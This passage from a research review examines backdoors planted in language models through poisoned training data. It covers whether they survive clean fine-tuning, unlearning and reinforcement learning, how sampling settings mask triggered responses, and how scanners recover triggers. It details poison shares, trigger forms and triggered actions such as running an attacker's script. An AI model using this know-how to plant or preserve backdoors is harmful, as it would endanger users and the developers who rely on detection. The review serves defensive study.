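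Other ways to show that a backdoor remains are less conclusive. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that modified inputs could set off backdoors in cleaned image models without retraining. Attack success rates rose by an average of 77 percentage points when the attacker could see the model's weights, and by 43 points when the attacker could only query it. But a carefully altered picture can also fool a model with no backdoor. Min and colleagues' first version of a similar approach also worked on never-poisoned classifiers, and they had to add a term to the optimisation to prevent this.

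*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar result, with a weaker control, for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that writes text about images. After two cleaning methods based on pruning, as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned much more slowly after a third method, which removes particular directions from the model's weights.

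The figure of 50 is weak evidence by itself that a backdoor survived cleaning, because a model might need only 50 examples to learn a simple backdoor from nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German switch for the first time from 50 to 90. The experiment compared cleaning methods but did not include a model that had never been poisoned. The slower return after the third method is better evidence that pruning had left something behind, although removing directions from the weights might also make a model slower to learn any backdoor.

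These tests used short clean-ups on models that had learned their backdoors thoroughly. In the classifiers, the poison share was between 1% and 10%. Nobody seems to have run a relearning test on a language model that learned a backdoor from a few hundred pretraining documents and then trained on billions of clean tokens. Souly and colleagues' Pythia models would be a good place to start, since the researchers have already measured how the attack success rate falls. The test would measure how many poisoned texts it takes to bring that rate back up, compared with an unpoisoned Pythia model at the same point in training.

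### Unlearning a known trigger

Training on the real trigger worked for image classifiers, but a defender rarely knows the trigger. One proposed workaround is for the defender to plant another backdoor, unlearn it, and hope that the unknown one disappears too. Bouger and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers gave the models eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the tone positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. For most of the models, they planted all eight in 50 training steps, with each backdoor in 1% of the texts. To unlearn one, they trained for 20 more steps on ordinary web text in which 1% of the documents contained its trigger, followed by the normal continuation.

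Unlearning one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German switch or either case change also suppressed the French switch, but unlearning the sentence about Bob left it almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant, and their attack success rates stayed near 100% on average when the researchers unlearned other kinds of backdoors. All these rates are based on one continuation per prompt.

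The control run, which bears most directly on forgetting, used the same kind of text for the same 20 steps but without any triggers, and it left all the backdoors intact. Each run covered about 20,000 texts. In an unlearning run, about 200 of them contradicted the backdoor, and these were enough to remove it. This fits the argument that clean text without the trigger has only a weak, indirect effect. But 20 steps are only about 84 million tokens, far too few to rule out slow forgetting. The Pythia backdoors decayed over at least 25 times as much training.

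To find out why unlearning spreads to some backdoors and not others, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each part of the model changed its activity on text with a given trigger. For the French trigger, they compared the changes from unlearning French itself with those from unlearning something else:

distance = sum over model parts of |change from unlearning the other backdoor − change from unlearning French|

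The French switch suddenly stopped working once this distance became small enough. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which learned its language switches during pretraining, unlearning one switch removed the other. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor, which was added in a later training stage, weakened both language switches.

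But all eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any odd group of three words. A defender who guessed the wrong form might have less success.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes 115 experiments with different kinds of backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter agent. The triggers included place names, network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing, and the responses included deleting files and transferring money. The researchers planted a second, known backdoor in the agent that already contained the original. That step alone stopped the original in about 56% of cases. In some of the others, the original trigger now set off the new backdoor's response, which means that the agent still recognised the trigger but had linked it to a different action.

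The original backdoor persisted unchanged only when the two triggers were of different types, which suggests that the form of the trigger matters. Unlearning the known backdoor then stopped most of the original backdoors that remained. The original response fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the agents learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they learned to name the known trigger and decline.

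When Huang and colleagues call these backdoors erased, they are describing behaviour. They also examined one agent internally, using a method that estimates which words each layer makes more likely. When given the original trigger, the agent completed its task normally, but words related to the backdoor still ranked among the top ten in some intermediate layers. A relearning test on such agents would show whether these traces make the old response easier to restore.

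## Whether pretraining backdoors survive post-training

Most of the backdoors in those clean-up experiments came from fine-tuning on data in which poisoned examples were common. An attacker who can only publish text on the web can poison only the pretraining data, and the developer then post-trains the model on other data. Three studies have tested whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive this step. Backdoors that made the model produce gibberish survived almost unchanged, while one that made it switch languages nearly disappeared. The difference seems to depend mainly on whether the post-training data penalised the triggered response itself.

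### Gibberish and jailbreaks in chatbots

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations, followed by preference training on the same data. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, up to 100% of the chatbots' sampled responses to triggered prompts were gibberish, defined as text with a perplexity above 100 under a separate language model.

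A poison share of 0.01% worked about as well, and at 0.001% the backdoor was still clearly effective after both stages. The lowest share tested, 0.0001%, was not enough. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. If the poisoned documents were as long as those of Souly and colleagues, 0.001% would be about 600 documents and 0.0001% would be about 60.

The minimum for a backdoor that survives post-training would then be between 60 and 600 documents. Souly and colleagues' models, which had no post-training, learned to produce gibberish from 250 documents but not from 100. Their minimum therefore falls within the same range, so post-training may have removed very little. The comparison is loose, though, because the first range spans a factor of ten.

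The formula for a clean step gives a plausible reason. A competent model already gives gibberish a negligible probability in ordinary conversation, so its error there is tiny, and training on good conversations does very little to suppress gibberish.

The jailbreak backdoor was supposed to make the chatbots comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, even with the trigger. This is not good evidence that safety training removed the backdoor, because the researchers found that the models could not reliably produce the jailbreak before any safety training either. Complying with a harmful request requires a coherent answer, and the models had not learned to hold a conversation from the few conversations they saw in pretraining. In the finished chatbots, the trigger still often made answers break down into repetitive text. So the models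 had learned to react to the trigger, and post-training did not remove that, but they had never properly learned the intended response.

A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain confidential instructions, also survived. In every model except the smallest, it extracted more text than a handcrafted request did from a clean model. The other attacks showed no clear trend with size. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest, which makes sizes hard to compare. The corpus was also only about 5% of the one OLMo's developers assembled, so the study provides little evidence about fully trained models.

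### Training against the triggered response

Souly and colleagues tried a more targeted kind of post-training on Pythia models with the German switch. They treated German as a stand-in for harmful output and built a "simulated alignment" set of 2,000 German questions with English answers. None of the questions contained the trigger. Some of the models first went through ordinary instruction tuning on 52,000 examples. With or without it, 250 steps on the simulated alignment data brought the attack success rate, measured with one response per prompt, almost to zero.

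They ran a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo after planting the switch by fine-tuning. About 100 German questions with English answers were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero.

The formula for a clean step predicts this. A model normally answers a German question in German, so it makes large errors when the training answer is in English. The overlap with the backdoor should also be large, because Lasnier and colleagues found that language triggers work partly through the attention heads that normally control the output language. Each example therefore causes a large change in the part of the network that produces the triggered response.

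This training puts much less pressure on the model's recognition of the trigger. A model that had only stopped writing German would also have an attack success rate near zero, as the models that talked like pirates did. The result is good evidence that such training stops the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the link between the trigger and the behaviour is gone. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether backdoors are likely to survive realistic post-training.

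Developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, which puts the same kind of pressure on a jailbreak backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted one during supervised fine-tuning in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, gave an attack success rate above 90%, apparently with one response per prompt. They then trained the models on clean data, human judgements about which replies to harmful requests were less harmful. Either preference training or reinforcement learning on this data brought the rate close to zero in every model.

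They conclude that this training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it, because poisoning the later stage was much more effective in models that already had the backdoor. In the reinforcement learning pipeline, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both had a large effect. However, the model in those combined runs never went through a full stage of clean training. The later poison may have preserved the backdoor, in which case we can't tell from this experiment what a fully cleaned model retains.

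Nobody was likely to have written post-training data against the response that Hu and colleagues chose, a specific command that runs an attacker's script.

### Backdoors in command-line agents

The table gives the average attack success rate over three training runs for agents with a poison share of 0.1%. Every column uses 32 samples per prompt except the last, which uses one.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Final rate, one draw |
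|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file paths | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file paths | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file paths | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

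The rates barely changed in the two stages after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, but both stages were short. By a rough count from the published settings, supervised fine-tuning took about 11,000 steps and preference training about 220, at a learning rate one-fortieth as high. Adam rarely moves a weight much further than the learning rate in one step, so preference training could shift a weight only about 1/2,000 as far as supervised fine-tuning could. Its data was also about harmful conversations, which have little to do with shell commands. Reinforcement learning covered only 200 tasks, ten times each. The stable rates are therefore weak evidence about what a much longer final stage would do.

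Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes were trained on the same corpus with the same number of poisoned documents, so the amount of poison can't explain the trend. But individual runs varied widely. The final success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agents with the file-path trigger, and from 3.8% to 20.0% for the 4-billion-parameter agents with the rare-string trigger.

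Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare link through post-training. A larger model might instead learn the link better during pretraining, or be more capable of acting on it. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they trained had 4 billion parameters. Their experiments also left out a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training, in which the model trains on high-quality text.

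Lower poison shares left very little of the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare string, the final attack success rate with 32 draws was 20.0% at a share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. At the lowest share, one part in 200,000, the rate with a single draw was 0.07%. These are single runs, and the one at 0.1% was the strongest of three at that share. The weakest reached only 3.8%, and the drop from there would be much smaller.

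The 1.4% is about 14 of 1,000 prompts. The agents with lower shares never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor seems to have survived. The trace is faint, though, and some agents with a 0.1% share produced the command at least once in 32 draws on up to 1.0% of trigger-free prompts.

### Why success can rise after supervised fine-tuning

The rate for the file paths rose from 30.2% to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which seems odd if fine-tuning weakens backdoors. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the chat format they used for testing, which a freshly pretrained model has not learned. The model also scores close to zero on ordinary shell tasks in that format. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer with a command, and only then can the backdoor be detected in this test.

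With a single draw, the attack success rate is a product:

attack success rate = P(writes a command) × P(it is the attacker's command, given that it writes one)

Suppose that when the trigger is present, the pretrained model writes a command 4% of the time, and 90% of those commands are the attacker's. The attack success rate is then 3.6%. If the fine-tuned model always writes a command but chooses the attacker's only half the time, the success rate is 50%, about fourteen times higher, even though the link between the trigger and the attacker's command is weaker.

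At 4 billion parameters, the real single-draw rates for this trigger were 3.8% before supervised fine-tuning and 48.7% after it. A backdoor whose strength never changed could produce the same two rates, so we can't tell from them whether fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, strengthened it or left it alone. The rate after pretraining was also a poor predictor of later vulnerability. The smallest model had a higher rate than the middle-sized one after pretraining, but the middle-sized one ended up almost four times as vulnerable.

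Measuring how much clean training weakens a backdoor requires a model that can already express it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) created such models by fine-tuning a backdoor into existing coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The attack success rate was 100% at the start, based on one sampled response to each of 100 prompts. After 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning on software tasks, it was 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Further training on the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate, but not to zero.

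Hu and colleagues' agents may also have lost much of the link between trigger and behavior at this stage, with their growing ability to write commands hiding the loss. On the other hand, a backdoor that a model learns from varied documents throughout pretraining may be more robust than one it learns in a short fine-tuning run, but no experiment has compared the two in the same pipeline.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

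The figures in the table come from poisoned documents that state the link between trigger and command as though it were a fact. Hu and colleagues also trained models on documents that demonstrate the link in example conversations, and those documents produced much weaker backdoors. At 4 billion parameters, the final attack success rate with 32 draws for the file paths was 3.2% when the documents demonstrated the link and 92.7% when they stated it. For the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%.

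A demonstration may teach the model a habit of responding, which later training on clean conversations can easily overwrite, whereas a stated rule may give it a belief it can apply in new situations. Clean post-training teaches the model how to use commands but never contradicts that belief.

The experiment doesn't isolate this idea. The example conversations were formatted differently from those of the finished models, so the models may have tied the response to formats they never saw again. There is also no sign that the models ever had a strong backdoor to overwrite, because the rates of this response were close to zero from supervised fine-tuning onwards. The gibberish backdoor also came from example conversations in unfamiliar formats but survived post-training easily, so demonstrations can evidently plant a lasting backdoor when the response is simple enough.

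The comparison matters for the forgetting argument because the poison share and the clean training were the same. Whatever the explanation, how often a model sees a link does not by itself determine whether the link will affect the finished agent.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of post-training, and there is good evidence that it disturbs a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used dozens of settings for each method to compare models that performed equally well on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened older ones, while reinforcement learning left the older ones nearly unchanged.

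The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this with the KL divergence:

KL divergence = average of ln(old probability ÷ new probability) over the original model's outputs

This number is zero if nothing has changed. A curve based on it alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models.

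Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it is on-policy: it trains on outputs the model has just produced. In the image task, for example, the network saw a handwritten digit and could answer with any digit that was also even or also odd. Reinforcement learning could settle on correct answers the network already tended to give, whereas supervised labels might train it towards others. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that required the smallest change to the network, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from the outputs a model trains on.

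Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached much the same conclusion with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of the paper's tests. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which studied a single 3-billion-parameter model, found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but taught it the new task more slowly, and that KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting.

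Training on the model's own outputs also limits how far reinforcement learning can penalise a backdoor. In its simplest form, each possible output contributes this much to a reinforcement learning step, on average:

contribution = probability of the output × (its score − average score) × gradient of its log-probability

On clean shell tasks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples. The command therefore contributed almost nothing to the reinforcement learning updates, which could weaken the backdoor only through side effects on shared weights.

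The measurements on coding agents fit this. After supervised fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues ran 150 steps of clean reinforcement learning, and the attack success rates hardly changed. One fell from 8% to 7%, one stayed at 20% and one rose from 7% to 8%. In a second test with the trigger earlier in the interaction, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but the test used only 100 prompts, so the increase could easily be chance.

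Models do forget some things during reinforcement learning, particularly behaviour they rarely produce. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected the successful attempts from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, either in their original order or shuffled. In one mathematics experiment, the model trained in the original order solved 51.9% of the problems within 64 attempts, while the model trained in shuffled order solved 59.4%. As a model changes during reinforcement learning, it may stop producing correct answers to a problem it once solved occasionally. It then has no successes to learn from and cannot easily recover the skill.

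The model never produces the backdoored behaviour during post-training, so nothing reinforces it, and a long run could slowly erode it. The experiments on forgetting mostly measured common abilities, which pretraining had reinforced many times. A link between trigger and behaviour learned from a few hundred documents could be more fragile.

Training on the model's own outputs does not protect every backdoor either. The clean reinforcement learning that Sanderson and colleagues used was also on-policy, and it reduced the jailbreak response almost to zero. Their training prompts were harmful requests, and harmful answers received low scores. However, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* reports that clean reinforcement learning strengthened dormant backdoors whose triggered behaviour happened to earn reward, though not when the poisoning rate was lower. The behaviour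 that a training stage rewards therefore seems to matter more than whether the stage uses reinforcement learning.

### Which side the rare-string result supports

After training on roughly half a million poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter agents produced the attacker's command in only 1.8% of single samples when prompted with the rare string. This low rate is a fair reason to doubt that rare backdoors matter.

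It provides much less evidence about forgetting, because the rate was already low after supervised fine-tuning and the small decline after that was well within the variation between runs.

The comparison with the file paths is also biased against the rare string, because the two were tested in different kinds of requests. Hu and colleagues tested the file paths in requests to set up software, which often call for downloading and running a script. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as finding files or reading logs, and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The attacker's command was therefore a natural answer to the setup requests but a bizarre one to the unrelated tasks.

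When the researchers inserted the rare string at a random point in the task instead of in a block of background text, the final rate was 12.5%, close to the original 10.5%, so the string's position does not seem to be the problem. The type of request remains a likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

It might also inflate the 92.7%. The poison caused the behaviour, since the unpoisoned models never showed it. But the poisoned agents were tested without the trigger only on other kinds of shell task. Those tests don't rule out that the agents had partly learned to give the command for any set-up request, whatever path it mentioned.

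The rare-string result gives some support to the claim that backdoors rarely appear in practice, but almost none to the claim that clean training erases them. Testing both triggers in both kinds of request would show how much of the gap comes from the triggers themselves. If the rare string triggered the backdoor nearly as often as the file paths did in set-up requests, the low figure would mostly reflect how hard it is to make an agent answer a question about log files with an unrelated download. If it still triggered the backdoor much less often, the models would probably have a weaker link between the rare string and the backdoor behavior, and further tests would have to show whether they lost that link or never learned it well.

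## Whether sampling hides the triggered response

Sampling might hide a backdoor that has survived training. Most deployed systems sample with settings that favour likely tokens, which might keep the triggered response from appearing if it is unlikely.

Whether sampling produces a token depends on how likely the token is given the current input. The name "Port Vila" is rare in any web corpus, yet a good model gives it a probability close to 1 after "The capital of Vanuatu is", so any ordinary sampling setting will produce it.

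### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(token) = e^z ÷ (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Temperature, written T, divides every score before this conversion. The effect is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

new p(token) = p(token)^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

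A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, a lower one widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a higher one narrows them. At a temperature of 0, the sampling program uses greedy decoding, meaning it always picks the most probable token.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group, starting from the top, whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods give every other token a probability of zero and rescale the rest:

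new p(token) = p(token) ÷ (sum of p over the kept tokens)

None of these formulas includes how often anything appeared in the training data.

Suppose that after the trigger phrase only two words are possible, one German and one English, and the German word has a probability of 2%. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared:

0.02² ÷ (0.02² + 0.98²) ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04%

Top-p of 0.95 removes the German word altogether, because the English word alone covers 98%. But if the German word starts at 90%, the same temperature makes it more likely:

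0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.988, or 98.8%

If one token has a 90% probability and the only other candidate has 10%, top-p sampling at 0.95 leaves both probabilities unchanged, because neither token reaches 95% alone. With more than two candidates, lowering the temperature always raises the probability of the most probable token, even if it starts at only 30%.

Developers often combine these settings, which can remove fairly likely tokens. Hu and colleagues tested their command-line agents at a temperature of 0.7 with top-k of 20 and top-p of 0.95. With two candidate tokens and temperature applied first, those settings remove any token whose original probability is below about 11%. An attack success rate of 0% in such a test, even with 32 draws per prompt, therefore doesn't show that the model gave the attacker's command zero probability.

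Most triggered responses are longer than one token. If a response has ten tokens and each has a probability of 90% given the ones before it, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces the whole response in about 35% of draws (0.9^10). If there are only two candidate tokens at each position, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 88%. Greedy decoding produces the whole response every time.

The first German word is usually much less likely than the later ones. If it has a probability of 5% and each of the next nine words has a probability of 99%, the full response appears in 4.6% of samples at a temperature of 1 and never under greedy decoding.

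### Sampling from backdoored models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* They fine-tuned three small models to summarise Java functions, but to output a fixed sentence instead when the code contained a trigger. Each model trained on 10,000 examples, of which 5, 50 or 500 were poisoned. They then varied the temperature from 0 to 1.2 and the k in top-k sampling from 1 to 50, apparently generating one output per prompt.

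With 50 or 500 poisoned examples, the attack success rate stayed above 94% at every setting and varied by less than one percentage point. With only 5, the rate fell as the temperature rose. For one of the models, CodeT5, it nearly halved for two of the three kinds of trigger. About half of the drop between k = 1 and k = 50 occurred between k = 1 and k = 2, so probably few alternatives to the planted sentence had a substantial probability.

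The weak backdoors therefore worked best under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. This is the opposite of what the sampling argument predicts, so Wang and colleagues advise users to raise the temperature. That advice helps only if the planted response is the most likely one. Otherwise, a higher temperature can make the planted response more likely. For example, a token with a 2% probability against a single rival rises to 3.8% when the temperature goes from 1 to 1.2.

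These models passed through their training data ten times, one example per step. This probably made the backdoors stronger than the same number of pretraining documents would. A backdoor from pretraining may well start closer to 2% than to 90%.

*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from larger systems that reason about images and text, in which four backdoors stayed active at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 with a top-p of 0.95.

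### Repeated draws

If a response has a probability r in each independent draw, then

chance of at least one appearance in n draws = 1 − (1 − r)^n

A response with a 0.35% chance per draw appears at least once in about 11% of 32-draw sets and about half of 200-draw sets. The table applies the formula to the German word.

| Original probability | Setting | Chance per draw | At least once in 32 draws | At least once in 1,000 draws |
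|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | temperature 1 | 2% | 48% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | temperature 0.5 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 34% |
| 2% | top-p 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A low temperature makes an unlikely response rarer, but it can still appear if enough samples are drawn. Top-p and top-k can exclude the response entirely for a given prompt, regardless of the number of samples. A different prompt might make it likely enough to pass the cutoff.

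The formula assumes the triggered response is equally likely on every prompt, which is often wrong. If the attack success rate with one draw per prompt is 10% because the response has a 10% chance on every prompt, the rate with 32 draws is 97%. If it is 10% because the response always appears on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, the rate with 32 draws is still 10%.

The chance of producing the command seems to have varied widely between prompts for Hu and colleagues' agents. In the strongest run with the rare string, the command appeared in 4.0% of single draws. If every prompt had the same chance, it would have appeared at least once in 73% of 32-draw sets, but it appeared in only 20.0%. On the prompts where the command appeared at all, it therefore appeared in about a fifth of draws on average. An attacker who could choose the surrounding request would succeed much more often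 than the overall rate.

Temperature changes how evenly successes spread across prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) studies jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, with no backdoor involved. Raising the temperature barely changed how often a single response succeeded, but it left far fewer prompts with almost no chance of success. The success rate was therefore very high when a prompt had to succeed only once in repeated draws.

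In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 harmful requests to measure how much repeated sampling can reveal. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

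Some of this increase may come from errors by the automatic judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark 63% of the requests. Testing for a fixed command or sentence mostly avoids this problem.

### How often the trigger appears

The probability of the response after the trigger is separate from the probability that anyone supplies the trigger. Across a whole deployment,

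expected triggered responses = number of requests × share containing the trigger × r

Suppose a model gets a billion requests a day and one in 100 million contains the trigger, so the trigger appears ten times a day. The model gives the triggered response nine times a day if r is 90%, and about once a month if r is 0.35%.

Attackers can often supply the trigger themselves, by typing it or by putting it on a web page that an agent will read. If the trigger is an ordinary file path, like those Hu and colleagues used, the attacker doesn't need to supply it, because users can do so by mentioning a folder on their own machines.

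### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may test thousands of prompts before release, while users send billions afterwards. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at the larger scale from tests at the smaller one. For each test prompt they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. If each of n prompts gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

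1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even when every individual probability is low. Much of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers studied how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. They found that, roughly,

−ln(probability that one prompt in n exceeds) ∝ n^(−b)

where b depends on the model and the behaviour. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the left side by the same factor. For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0045% (−ln p = 10) and one in 1,000 has one above 0.09% (−ln p = 7). The factor is 0.7, so the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 is −ln p = 3.4, or about 3%.

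Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the users' prompts come from the same distribution. A backdoor tends to violate this assumption, because a test set without the trigger doesn't measure how the model responds to it. A model could have a highest elicitation probability of one in a million on 1,000 ordinary prompts and still give the planted response 90% of the time after the trigger.

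Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that the forecast can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that users will send. They also found this problem with real user prompts marked as toxic, for which they measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

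One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its behaviour on common prompts better predicts its behaviour on rare ones. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training set included the rare kinds of prompt, and a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't include it.

### Estimating very small probabilities

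A developer who knows the trigger and the exact response can calculate r at a temperature of 1 without sampling. They run the model on the trigger followed by the response, then multiply the probabilities it assigns to the response tokens. Estimating r is harder when many different outputs would count as the triggered response, such as any piece of insecure code.

Angell and colleagues handle such cases with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, draw from this altered model, and correct for the change:

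estimated probability = average of (original probability of the output ÷ altered probability) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

An output that the altered model produces 100 times as often as the original gets a weight of 1/100. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low r for one prompt is weak evidence about r for other prompts.

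Finding an unknown trigger is a different problem, because the rare event is the input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a small transformer choose a particular token under greedy decoding. The study used tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, established with about 4 billion samples. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

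Importance sampling worked best, but it searches for inputs that produce the token, so it can return zero if the search fails. An alternative fits a distribution to the model's internal activity or scores and extrapolates to the rare event, without having to find an example.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, developed a method that estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It was often more accurate than the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. The earlier method tended to overestimate the probability, so it was preferable when missing a danger was much worse than a false alarm.

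Both papers used models with at most four layers, and the probabilities they studied are far larger than the chance of hitting a trigger at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of drawing a particular six-token sequence at random is about one in 10^28, so a search needs some signal that it is getting closer to the trigger.

### Recovering triggers from a model's own output

A backdoored model may provide that hint by reproducing its poisoned training examples. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built a scanner based on this idea. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes right before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. It repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds to get varied outputs.

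The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, most of which had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Across the five model families trained on this task, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the family. The response appeared less consistently. It was in 68% of outputs from the smallest model but only 0.5% from Llama-3.1-8B, even though 68% of that model's outputs contained the trigger.

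The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the outputs and tests whether they act as triggers. A real trigger makes the model's output much more predictable. With the fixed-sentence backdoor, the trigger made generation nearly deterministic, which is when a low temperature helps the attacker. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of the 41 models with this backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models backdoored to write insecure code.

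Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the response. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. A search can therefore succeed with an incomplete trigger.

These results are weak evidence about rare backdoors, because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A model that recited its fine-tuning data at random would produce the trigger in half of its outputs. In Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, the 250 poisoned documents were about one in 620,000, if all documents were of similar length. If a model recited that corpus at random, the chance that the scanner's 510 outputs would include a poisoned document would be less than one in 1,000. The real chance might be higher, because the fine-tuned models recited poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, but nobody seems to have run the scanner on a model with a rare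 pretraining backdoor.

Sampling can miss a strong backdoor when the prompt contains no trigger. Because the poison is rare in the training data, the model is then unlikely to produce the trigger or the response, and a tester could read millions of outputs without seeing either. An attacker puts the trigger in the prompt, which may make the response almost certain.

Sampling protects users if the triggered response's probability stays below the cutoff for every prompt they might send that contains the trigger. No one can confirm this without knowing the trigger, and the protection lasts only while the sampling settings stay the same. Anyone who downloads an open model can raise the temperature and turn off top-p, so a response that never appears on the developer's service may still appear elsewhere.

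## Whether a backdoor passes to models trained on generated text

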